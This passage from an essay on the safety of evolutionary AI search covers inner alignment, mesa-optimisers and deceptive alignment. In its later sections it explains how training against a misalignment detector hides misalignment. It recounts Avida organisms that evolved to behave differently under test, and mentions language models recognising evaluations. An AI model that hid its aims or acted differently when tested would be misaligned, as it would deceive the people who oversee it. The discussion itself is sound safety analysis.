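The 50 runs in the first row differed only in their random numbers, so only chance determined which of them evolved EQU. The successful runs also varied widely in how they evolved it, taking from 51 to 721 genetic changes along their lines of descent. No single simpler function was present in all of them just before EQU evolved.

Earlier mutations also affected what evolved later in the same run. In one line of descent, a mutation destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half, but the next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so EQU depended on it. In three of the 23 successful lines, EQU depended on a harmful mutation that came immediately before it.

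Even so, the rewards had a large and consistent effect. EQU never evolved when it was the only function rewarded, even though those runs produced more distinct programs on average. Someone who had seen the first 50 standard runs could reasonably forecast that about half of the next 50 would evolve EQU, but not which ones, and could make such a forecast only for outcomes that someone had thought to count.

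In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, Wagenaar and Adami (2004) moved evolved populations of digital organisms to new environments. The populations adapted quickly, but their history still had a significant effect on their fitness. This effect was stronger when the new environment was similar to the old one than when it was very different. In both cases, the populations quickly lost the ability to perform computations that no longer earned a reward. A designer should therefore not expect evolved caution to last once selection stops favouring it.

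### Evidence that evolution repeats itself

Separate lineages often evolve similar solutions, which biologists call convergent evolution. For example, bacteria and archaea, two distinct groups of single-celled organisms, independently evolved rotary motors for swimming. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues from many such cases that evolution is predictable.

A collection of striking cases does not show how often convergence fails to happen. Blount describes a more systematic count by Geerat Vermeij, who examined 78 major innovations in the history of life and found that 55 had evolved more than once. The other 23 seem to have evolved only once, but they tend to be much older, so evidence of other origins may have disappeared.

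Evolution on separate islands is close to repeated runs of the same process. *Anolis* lizards on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico independently evolved largely the same set of body types, each suited to a particular way of life. Day geckos on islands in the Indian Ocean had apparently similar opportunities but evolved a different set. Blount notes that history can cause repetition, because it limits what a group can easily become. The lizards' similarity therefore does not show that the environment alone determined the result.

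Runs of an evolutionary search that start from the same program and use the same encoding are like closely related species, so their results should resemble each other more than those of unrelated runs. A designer who finds a reliable pattern across such runs should test whether it still holds with a different encoding.

Evolution also tends to converge more on what organisms do than on how they do it. Woodpeckers dig grubs out of dead wood with their beaks, while the aye-aye, a lemur, uses its fingers. A biologist might have predicted that some animal would evolve to eat the grubs, but not how it would reach them. With a household robot, the danger may lie in how it does a task, which is the harder part to predict.

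Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that open-ended search may have broad regularities like these, which designers could learn to exploit. They consider the biological evidence too mixed to support a simple conclusion, and call for experiments on the search systems themselves.

### Whether there is a shortcut

If there is no shortcut for predicting the result of an evolutionary search, the only way to find out is to run it. Expert judgement is one possible shortcut, but it can fail. Ellefsen and Clune (2015), in an article for *Laboratory News*, describe a team that evolved many ways for a six-legged robot to walk, each with its feet touching the ground for a different share of the time. The team thought that walking with no foot contact was impossible, but the search produced a robot that did it by flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows.

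A stronger claim is that some questions about evolution are undecidable, meaning that no single program can answer them correctly in every case. Alan Turing's classic example of an undecidable question is whether a given computer program will ever stop.

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, prove a related result. Their evolving system follows a computable rule without randomness and has infinitely many possible states. It lives in an environment that also follows a computable rule. The system counts as adapted at time t if

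K(E(t) | M(t)) ≤ ε

Here M(t) is the state of the system, E(t) is the environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that computes the environment from that state. An adapted system therefore contains nearly all the information needed to reconstruct its environment, with at most ε bits missing.

The paper's definition of strong open-ended evolution requires a system to become adapted infinitely often, and its adapted states to grow more complex without limit and without large setbacks. This differs from the definition based on novelty and learnability. The paper uses three measures of complexity, all of which give low values to both random noise and simple patterns, and high values only to states with a lot of structure.

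The theorem states that no program can list all the times at which such a system is adapted. Any program can find only a limited number of them. No program can compute the sequence of ways in which the system is adapted at those times, either.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program could list the adapted times. Then specifying the 5,000th adapted state would take only this program, the system's rules and starting conditions, and the number 5,000. Only the number changes from one adapted state to the next, and for infinitely many states it is effectively random and adds almost no structure. Those states can therefore have little more structure than the program, rules and starting conditions, so complexity cannot keep growing as the definition requires.

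The theorem rules out only a complete list of adapted times over an unlimited future. Anyone can still find out what the system looks like after a million steps by running it for that many steps, and the theorem does not rule out a faster way to predict a run of fixed length.

Its assumptions also limit where it applies. A real computer has finite memory, so a program without outside input must eventually stop or repeat itself, and questions about its future are decidable in principle. This has little practical use, since even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states. More importantly, the paper's only example of strong open-ended evolution is not computable, because its rule requires a solution to Turing's problem. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues therefore do not show that any program people can run behaves this way.

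Many particular systems are also easy to predict, even when the general problem is undecidable. A program that only prints one word will stop, though no method can determine for every program whether it stops. Nobody can say in advance which Avida runs will evolve EQU, but the operators know that every program will be made of the same 26 instructions and will output 32-bit strings. Such limits can be enough for safety, as with the generator of chess problems.

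### Products that resist explanation

After a search finishes, its designers can examine the product directly but may still not understand it. The best-known example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex and described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). He used a chip whose cells change their functions and connections when a computer loads new settings. The circuit could use a 10-by-10 block of cells and had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone without a clock signal. Thompson tested every candidate on the physical chip, so selection could favour any electrical effect that helped, including those that engineers normally try to avoid.

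The final circuit performed its task, but some of its cells had no wired connection through which they could influence the output. When Thompson disabled these cells, the circuit performed worse. Ellefsen and Clune write that the researchers suspected magnetic effects but did not know exactly how the circuit worked. It also worked reliably only over a range of about 10°C, roughly the range in which it had evolved.

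Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), argue that such opacity matters when people need to check a decision. In their example, a bank uses a learning program to assess mortgage applications, and a rejected applicant accuses it of racial discrimination. The program is not given applicants' race, yet it approves fewer and fewer Black applicants. The reason may be nearly impossible to find if the program is a complicated neural network or a product of evolution, but an auditor can read the rules of a decision tree and might discover that it penalises people who have lived in very poor areas.

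How hard an evolved product is to explain depends more on its form than on the search that made it. Evolution can produce decision trees or readable program code, and gradient descent also produces networks that are hard to explain. Open-ended search may make interpretation harder because it could invent new kinds of networks. Ecoffet and colleagues note that many methods for interpreting networks require manual analysis and suit only particular designs. Neuroscientists face a similar task with the brain, which also evolved, and have not finished it.

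Some small evolved products are much easier to analyse. Lenski and colleagues replaced each of the 60 instructions in one evolved Avida program with a blank, one at a time, and found that EQU depended on 35 of them. But this method can undercount the instructions a program needs. In another program, only 17 instructions seemed necessary, two fewer than in the shortest version the researchers could write by hand. Some parts of that program could stand in for one another, so removing any one of them made no difference.

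### Whether evolved networks are easier to read

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that evolved networks can be better organised than trained ones. The researchers took the evolved network that draws the Skull from Picbreeder and used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same structure, to draw the same picture. The two skulls look identical. These networks calculate a colour for each point in a picture, so the researchers could also display the activity of every internal unit as a picture.

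In the evolved network, the left and right sides match from an early layer onwards, and different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth wider or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two sides match only in the final layer, and changing any one weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results.

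Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network uses separate mechanisms where one could do the job, for example to draw the two sides of a symmetrical face. It is entangled because mechanisms for unrelated features interfere with each other. A fault in such a network would be hard to find, and repairing it could easily damage something else.

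The paper suggests that language models may have the same problem. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong in all three trials with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This is consistent with the model using different mechanisms for the same sum, but six trials of an old model are weak evidence about current ones.

The skull comparison is a limited defence of evolution. Each network draws only one picture, and the researchers call this a toy domain. The comparison also cannot show which difference between the two methods produced the better organisation. Picbreeder had no fixed target, and its networks grew from simpler ones, so later features could build on an existing symmetry. The trained network started at full size with random weights.

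Kumar and colleagues also expect fractured representations in evolutionary algorithms, especially those that optimise a single fixed objective, so their finding offers little reassurance about networks evolved to maximise one score. Networks that grow gradually in a search without a fixed target are more promising.

The two networks draw the same skull, so comparing their pictures cannot show which is better organised. Researchers can see the difference only by looking inside the networks or changing their weights. Further training or mutation also changes weights, so two systems that behave identically when their developers approve them may respond very differently to the next update.

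## What evolved agents themselves come to pursue

Two systems that behave identically may be trying to achieve different things. For example, a robot vacuum that sought the rattle of grit would clean as well as one that sought dirt, until it found an open bag of rice, which would also rattle.

A gap between the explicit incentive and the agent incentive is a separate fault from reward misspecification. Suppose an infallible judge scores each robot on exactly what the owner wants, including the comfort of the cat. A robot that seeks the rattle rather than the dirt can still score highest, because everything that rattled in the trial homes was dirt. Rewriting the score would not help, because every score was correct. The designer would have to add trial homes where something other than dirt rattles, such as spilled rice, or find some other way to learn what the robot seeks.

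Many evolved products, such as antennas, have no aims. A controller that turns each sensor reading into a fixed movement has none either, though it may still do damage in a new place. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and four colleagues analysed trained systems that do have aims. These systems are themselves optimisers, which search among possible actions or plans for those that do well on an objective represented inside the system. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system a mesa-optimiser, and the problem of matching its objective to the training objective inner alignment. Ecoffet and colleagues adapted their levels of objective partly from this work, but they attribute incentives to any evolved agent that can learn.

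### Why the aims might differ

The argument for expecting a gap has four premises:

1. Selection acts only on what candidates do in the training surroundings.
2. Many different inner aims lead to the same behaviour there.
3. Nothing in the search favours the intended aim over the others.
4. The surroundings change when people put the agent to use, and the aims then lead to different behaviour.

If all four hold, an agent with the intended aim would be a lucky accident.

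The first premise nearly follows from how the loop works. Designers can also select on a candidate's structure, as researchers did by penalising connections in evolved networks, but they could select on aims only if they could read them. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, explains that this is hard in complex, open-ended surroundings because goals arise within the system and keep changing with the surroundings.

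The second premise depends on how varied the training is. Suppose a robot scores 10 in an ordinary home whatever it seeks, but one trial home in fifty contains an open bag of rice, where a rattle seeker scores 0 and a dirt seeker still scores 10. Rattle seekers then average 9.8 and dirt seekers 10. If the designer chooses parents in proportion to fitness, the ratio of rattle seekers to dirt seekers shrinks by 2% per generation. A population that starts half and half would still contain about 12% rattle seekers after 100 generations, but fewer than 2% after 200. Given enough generations, selection can therefore favour one goal over another even if they rarely lead to different behaviour. If no trial home contains rice, the ratio changes only by chance.

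The third premise is too strong, because every search reaches some aims more easily than others. Random mutation probably reaches an aim that depends on a single sensor more easily than one that requires a model of the whole home, which favours the rattle. A language model that writes the changes, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, may favour the intended aim instead, since it can read a description of the task. It would be safer to say that the search does not reliably favour the intended aim.

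The fourth premise is more about the setting than the search. A robot that stays in the factory cell where it evolved may never meet a situation in which the aims lead to different behaviour. New surroundings do harm only if they differ in a way that is relevant to the aim. For example, a rattle seeker will still clean a home well if the wallpaper is unfamiliar.

### When the best inner reward is not fitness

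Experiments with simulated learners support a stronger version of the third premise in some cases. Selection can actively favour an inner aim that differs from fitness, even when fitness is exactly what the designer wants.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set up the problem as two nested searches. Within its lifetime, an agent learns to collect as much inner reward as it can. An outer search compares inner rewards by the fitness of the agents that learn from them. The best inner reward is

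r* = arg max E[F(h)]

where h is the life history of an agent that learns from reward r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over the environments the agent might be born into. The outer search picks the r with the highest average.

Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 inner rewards for an agent that lived for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The best reward gave a hungry agent −0.01 per step when it was not thirsty and −0.05 when it was, a penalty for thirst that the fitness function lacked. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, since some rewards made agents so keen on drinking that they ate less.

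A later experiment shows a much larger difference. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, placed an agent in a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the agent could not detect it until it reached the same square. Whenever the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The inner reward had two parts:

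reward = a × (1 if just fed, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation, so the second part rewards variety.

| Inner reward | a | b | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness itself | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for worms did far worse than one rewarded for nothing. It planned as though its current observation contained all the relevant information, so it kept expecting food where it had found food before, and got stuck. The reward for variety made up for this weakness by keeping the agent moving.

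The best reward function gives little weight to worms. Repeating an action immediately earns nothing for variety, while an action last taken ten steps ago earns 0.989 × 0.9 ≈ 0.89, about six times as much as being fed. Someone who read this formula without knowing its history would probably conclude that the agent's main goal was to explore and that eating worms was a minor one.

This reward can become a handicap when the environment changes. Suppose each worm reappears at once on the same square. An agent that stays there and eats at every step earns 0.147 per step, while one that cycles through ten different moves, eating once per cycle, earns about 0.89 + 0.015 ≈ 0.91. An agent with this reward would therefore leave the food and eat about a tenth as often as it could, whereas an agent that cared only about worms would do well to stay put. The fitness function counted worms accurately throughout,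 so misspecification is not the cause.

Singh and colleagues searched the possible rewards directly, without an evolutionary algorithm. Their results therefore show which inner rewards selection would favour, but an evolutionary run might not find them. The results also depend on the learner being limited. The paper quotes the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a full understanding of the world would do best by simply valuing the number of its descendants. Valuing intermediate things such as food and sex helps agents that lack this understanding.

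More capable learners should therefore have less need of substitute aims. That weakens the pressure towards aims that differ from the intended one, but it does not produce the intended aim, because a capable agent may score well whatever it wants. Hubinger and his colleagues describe an extreme case, deceptive alignment, in which a system understands its training and behaves well to prevent that training from changing its objective.

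### Experiments with inherited goals

Other researchers let evolution find the inner reward. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, gave each simulated agent two small neural networks. One chose actions, starting from inherited weights that the agent changed by learning. The other rated how good the current situation was, using inherited weights that stayed fixed. If the rating rose after an action, the agent became more likely to repeat it. The rating network thus supplied the agent's innate goals, which the agent passed on if it lived long enough to reproduce.

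In the original experiment, populations that both evolved and learned reportedly lasted longest, but the write-up included no statistical tests and too few details to repeat the experiment exactly. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the experiment in a world with plants, predators and trees to shelter in. They ran each kind of agent 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps per run.

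| Kind of agent | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The combination did best here too, but it outlasted learning alone by only 6%. Runs this short leave little time for good goals to evolve. The comparison also measured only survival, so it cannot show what the agents came to value. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of weighted rules, survival rose to 1,277 steps. Such rules are in principle easier to read than network weights, which might let people inspect evolved goals directly.

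Batali and Grundy (1996) point out in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that at least one such system of goals has to be innate. If an agent learned what to value, it would need another system of goals to judge that learning, and this would repeat endlessly unless one of the systems was innate. They also note that Ackley and Littman made the task fairly easy, because the rating network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these directly determined which agents died and which reproduced. Their own agents lived in abstract worlds of 16 situations, where nothing indicated which features affected fitness. In some of these worlds, evolution still produced ratings accurate enough to guide learning. The ratings tended to distort the world systematically, but the distortions often improved behaviour, for instance by building a useful strategy into what the agent valued.

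An inner reward also follows fitness less closely when it has little effect on fitness. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulated agents that inherited reward functions with small mutations. The rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal foods, and a very plentiful food supply stopped evolution. If the same holds for robots, an inherited concern for the cat is likely to be unreliable when the cat seldom affects the score.

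An inner reward that leaves out one part of fitness can nearly wipe out a population. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, simulated agents that had to find edible plants among poisonous ones and could choose when to mate. The agents learned from a reward for gaining energy. Mating took a third of each parent's energy, so they learned to avoid it. They reproduced about once every 3,000 steps, while their average age was 1,000, and after 15,000 steps the population had almost disappeared.

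The researchers then changed the learning signal for mating from its energy cost to a fixed reward. Even a reward of zero saved the population, because nearly every other action had a negative value. But the learners often survived by staying inactive to save energy, without learning which plants were poisonous. The researchers had set these rewards by hand, so the experiment shows the effects a gap between reward and fitness can have, but not how often evolution produces one. They suggest letting evolution set the reward for mating, which could have closed this gap because agents that wanted to mate would have left more offspring.

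### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* that evolutionary programming is unsuited to building an AI that must keep the same goal while repeatedly improving itself. The method works by chance variation and does not precisely preserve its target in the code it produces. The code does what the designer asked most of the time in the tested conditions, but it may also do something else.

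The objection is strong because the risk of losing part of the goal accumulates over repeated rewrites. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving some part of the goal, and the failures are independent, that part has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites. This applies to the parts of the goal that no one scores, because selection can discard lineages that lose the parts that affect the score.

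Much the same objection applies to gradient descent, which also adjusts a system according to its behaviour on a limited set of cases. No practical method achieves exact preservation. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust long chains of unchecked self-modification, but a weaker reason to prefer gradient descent to evolution.

### Human evolution as evidence

Human beings are the best-known case of an evolutionary process that produced agents with aims of their own. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, but people pursue food, sex, company and much else. Ecoffet and colleagues call these desires proxies that encouraged survival and reproduction in the environments where our ancestors lived. Hunger, for example, made people take in energy. In rich countries, more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation, and birth control lets people satisfy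 sexual desire without having children.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares build on this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ancestral humans benefited from a taste for sugar and fat, and their descendants invented ice cream and then sweeteners with almost no calories. Someone who knew only what evolution had selected for would have struggled to predict either. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI developers to face the same problem. Training would give a powerful AI preferences related to what its makers rewarded, but once it had more options, it would satisfy those preferences in ways its makers never wanted.

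Quintin Pope disputes the comparison between evolution and AI training in the 2023 essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outrun whatever kept its aims in line. Pope argues that evolution shaped the brain's inner rewards and ways of learning, and each person then learned almost everything else from scratch. A brain goes through an enormous number of learning steps for each step of evolution, and most of what it learned is lost at death. Developers, by contrast, adjust the network they will use throughout its training.

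Pope also rejects the example of ice cream, because people learn to like it by eating it and finding it rewarding. On this view, ancestral and modern people are learners with different experience, not one trained system that behaves strangely after its release. The practical lesson would be to avoid rewarding an AI for things its makers don't want. That works only if the makers can recognise those things when they reward them, which is hard when they select on a proxy measure.

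Human evolution is better evidence about some kinds of evolutionary search than about others. If, as Pope argues, it is a poor comparison for ordinary training because evolution worked through inner rewards, it should be a better one where designers evolve a learner's inner rewards, as Ackley and Littman did. Evolution strategies adjust a model's weights directly, so in this respect they resemble gradient descent. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves code around a frozen model, and any aims its agents have may come largely from that model. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes a mixed case, in which networks inherit weights, learn by gradient descent, and leave offspring according to how well they perform after learning.

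Yudkowsky and Soares can accept much of what Pope says about the two processes. Their inference relies on a similarity that remains: gradient descent, like evolution, keeps whatever inner workings produce good results, without anyone choosing them. But the human case cannot show how large the resulting gap will be in a system that developers can test, retrain and partly inspect.

Another difference is that early humans could not have wanted to maximise their genetic fitness, because nobody had the concept. Biologists defined the modern version, inclusive fitness, only in 1964. A language model trained on human writing already has some grasp of honesty and harm, so further training can reinforce something closer to the intended aim than evolution could. It may not do so, since a model can understand an aim without pursuing it.

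Jacob Cannell's 2023 essay *Evolution Solved Alignment* argues, to the contrary, that human brains have so far served evolution's incentive very well, if success is measured by the number of gene copies. There are about eight billion humans, while no other great ape species numbers even a million. Individuals who use contraception do not change this overall result.

Cannell is right that imperfect inner aims can produce excellent scores, as the explorer with a slight taste for worms also shows. But the size of the human population reflects past success, and much of its recent growth came from falling death rates. United Nations estimates put the average number of births per woman at nearly five in 1950 and about 2.25 in 2024. Replacement takes about 2.1, so if the average settled at 1.5, each generation would be nearly 30% smaller than the last. A designer also has to care about more than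 the total, because millions of well-behaved copies of a robot would not make up for one that did something catastrophic.

Selection may eventually narrow the gap between what humans pursue and what increases their fitness, if people who want more children leave more descendants and pass that wish on. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a reward aligned with evolution when maximising it also maximises fitness, and states that evolution slowly aligns rewards in this way. Contraceptives spread within a few generations, which gave selection little time to respond. On this account, the gap depends on how fast the environment changes compared with how fast selection can act.

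Domestic animals are a more encouraging case. Breeders selected dogs and foxes for friendly behaviour, and the animals seem to be friendly by inclination, well beyond the situations in which they were selected. This is weak evidence about artificial agents, because dogs descend from social animals that already had a capacity for attachment. Human evolution is a single case, so it is better evidence that a large gap can arise between what selection favours and what agents pursue than of how often one will.

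### When a gap is welcome

Ecoffet and colleagues see a benefit in the gap between what evolution selected for and what people pursue. Reason presumably spread because it helped people survive and reproduce, but people now use it to question their own desires. If people organised society solely to maximise reproduction, they would have to give up much of what they value, including creativity, love, justice and deep intellectual interests. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth comes from this departure from evolution's incentive. They conclude that designers of open-ended search might even want their agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them.

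People make this judgement by standards that the gap itself helped to create. An evolved agent with quite different aims might be just as pleased with its own departure, but its makers might not be. Unlike evolution, a designer has wishes that the agent can fail to meet. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that a highly capable agent could understand that its goal was trivial and pursue it anyway, so intelligence alone may not lead it to better aims. They note that agents might be more likely to converge on human moral judgements if ethical rules are objective truths, but philosophers dispute whether they are.

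Whether a gap helps or harms the designer depends partly on the quality of the score. If the robot scored on the weight of dirt had evolved a liking for clean floors, it would have had no reason to puncture its bag, and its departure from the explicit incentive would have protected the owner from a bad score. If the infallible judge had scored the robots, no such departure could have been better, by the owner's standards, than following the explicit incentive.

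## Testing an evolved system before release

Before switching on an evolved household robot, people would want to know whether it seeks dirt or only the sound of rattling grit. Engineers can check most machines by running tests, reading the design, and comparing the product with a specification of what it must and must not do. An evolved system often has no full specification and no readable design, so nearly all the confidence in it has to come from tests.

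The fitness function cannot replace a specification, because it covers only what the designers thought to score. The lack of a specification also makes test results harder to judge. Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testers must determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it. They were writing about programs such as flight controls, where a specification can settle whether an answer is correct. Without one, someone has to decide whether a household robot has failed if it lifts a sleeping cat off the carpet to clean underneath.

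### The limit on rare failures

Suppose a robot has the same small probability p of failing at each action, whatever happened before. The chance of at least one failure in n actions is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a robot fails 0.1% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 3,000 independent trials is about 95%. A designer who sees none can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, in the sense that a robot with a higher rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. That may be good enough for one robot that acts a few times a day. But if all the robots in use together perform a million actions a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day.

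If n trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. To show that a million daily actions will cause at most one failure a day on average, the designer needs about 3 million clean trials. If each trial takes a minute, 1,000 robots working day and night can finish in about two days. Showing at most one failure a year on average takes about 1.1 billion clean trials, which would keep the same robots busy for about two years.

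Butler and Finelli consider an aircraft system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified as "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way.

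Repairing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem, because the remaining faults take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program still failed on 98% of inputs after one bug was removed, on 11% after two, and on 0.08% after six. They extended this trend to the reliability an aircraft needs and estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to find at ten inputs per second. A repair also produces a new system, to which the earlier clean trials do not strictly apply. It is especially hard to argue that a repair changed nothing else in an evolved design that no one can read.

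Another approach is to let several versions of a system vote. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, at least two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Robots from one evolutionary run have common ancestors and have passed the same trials, so they probably share even more of their faults.

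Very high reliability is easier to demonstrate for systems that act rarely and whose decisions can be tested quickly. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing cuts the expected wait for a failure from over a million years to 16 days. They warn that systems with such infrequent inputs usually need more time to process each one. To test a robot that quickly, designers need a simulator, and the result depends on how closely the simulator matches the world.

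Testers can also search for failures instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. Lehman suggests using evolutionary methods that favour variety to generate many different test scenarios, which might reveal rare but important faults. Such a search could put the household robot in a kitchen with an open bag of rice long before random trials did. But if it finds no failures, the 3/n bound does not apply, because the scenarios are not a random sample of ordinary use. Random trials in homes without rice also do not give a bound for homes with it.

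### A test that also guides the search

A test loses much of its value if the search can keep trying until something passes. Suppose 1% of lineages have a fault that appears once in 1,000 actions, which a final test of 3,000 trials would miss 5% of the time, and that sound lineages always pass.

If the designer holds the test back until the end and uses it once, all 99,000 sound lineages and 50 of the 1,000 flawed ones will pass. The chance that a lineage is flawed falls from 1% before the test to about 0.05% among those that pass. If flawed lineages can instead vary and retake the test, and each try is independent, many more of them will pass.

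| Tries allowed | Flawed lineages that pass, out of 1,000 | Share of passing lineages that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 226 | 0.23% |
| 10 | 401 | 0.40% |
| 50 | 923 | 0.92% |

After 50 tries, a pass is hardly any evidence that the system is sound, even though the test is still just as accurate on each try.

The calculation assumes that variation can change whether the flaw shows up in the test but never removes the flaw. If some mutations repaired it, retrying would do some good. The calculation also assumes that repeated tests are independent. If a test instead detected 95% of flaws every time and the other 5% never, retrying would not help a lineage whose flaw stayed the same to pass, and the share would remain at 0.05%. Selection could make matters worse than in the table if lineages that showed the flaw less often left more descendants, because they might then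 need far fewer than 50 tries.

Matt MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, uses a similar example to compare two ways of using a test for misalignment, where an AI's aims differ from those its developers intended. In it, only 10% of the developers' training ideas produce an aligned model. The test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, and a slight change to a misaligned model is enough to make it pass.

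If the developers penalise the model during training for failing the test, the training will probably make any misalignment undetectable. A model that passes then has only about a 10% chance of being aligned. If they save the test for the end, discard any model that fails and start again with another idea, the chance is 50%. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned would pass, so they have to train between five and six models, on average, to get one that passes. MacDermott notes that the 50% follows from the assumptions, while the 10% is a judgement about how training would probably go.

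Evolutionary search combines features of both methods. It discards candidates that fail and breeds from those that pass, so traits that help candidates pass can accumulate. To keep a held-out test useful, designers have to avoid using it to choose parents, and they have to start a fresh run after a failure. They can also undermine the test by adjusting the fitness function after each failure until a run passes. MacDermott accepts that developers often use test results to choose what to try next, but says that in practice this leads to much less overfitting than training on the test does.

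Fresh runs help less if they all tend to fail for the same reason. A comment under MacDermott's post makes this point about the training ideas, since alignment might be easy enough that many of them work or so hard that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Developers who keep starting again will eventually get a pass either way, so the chance that their model is aligned is back to 10%. The number of failures then matters, because a model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned, but one that passes on the third has only about a 1% chance. Evolutionary runs with the same fitness function and encoding are likely to share flaws, so designers should report how many runs failed before one passed.

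MacDermott also concedes that a held-out test does little good if it is weak and aligned models are rare. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned to just about 2%.

The search cannot learn from a test that is held back. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful when held back for testing. If the designers of a household robot kept every trial with a cat for the final test, nearly all their robots might fail it. They could include some cats during the search and keep other animals and situations for the final test.

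### Organisms that behaved differently under test

In an experiment with Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves and compete, the programs evolved to behave differently when tested, without any intention to deceive. Charles Ofria's account appears in the 2018 collection of surprising results by Lehman and colleagues.

Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. The organisms could replicate faster by performing rewarded tasks, and he wanted to prevent this so that he could study robustness to harmful mutations separately. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

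Replication rates stayed level at first but later began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs and to replicate quickly otherwise.

This did not require any organism to understand the test. Some mutations made organisms faster in the ordinary environment. The system deleted the mutants that were also faster on the test inputs, while those that happened to stall on them survived and left more descendants than their slower competitors. The test therefore selected for organisms that were fast in the ordinary environment but stalled on the test inputs.

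Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the ordinary environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could benefit from the task afterwards. Testing each mutant ten times would have cut that chance to about 0.1%, but an organism that performed the task 5% of the time would have passed all ten tests about 60% of the time.

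The method that finally worked tracked replication rates along each lineage and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. The outcome no longer depended on how a mutant behaved in one isolated test.

The Avida organisms could evolve this behaviour because the test differed detectably from ordinary life and decided which of them survived. Making tests realistic reduces the first problem, and keeping them out of selection avoids the second. A held-out test should still be as close to ordinary use as possible, because a system may react to a test for reasons unrelated to passing it. Some language models of 2026 show signs of recognising evaluations, as OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra.

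### The reality gap

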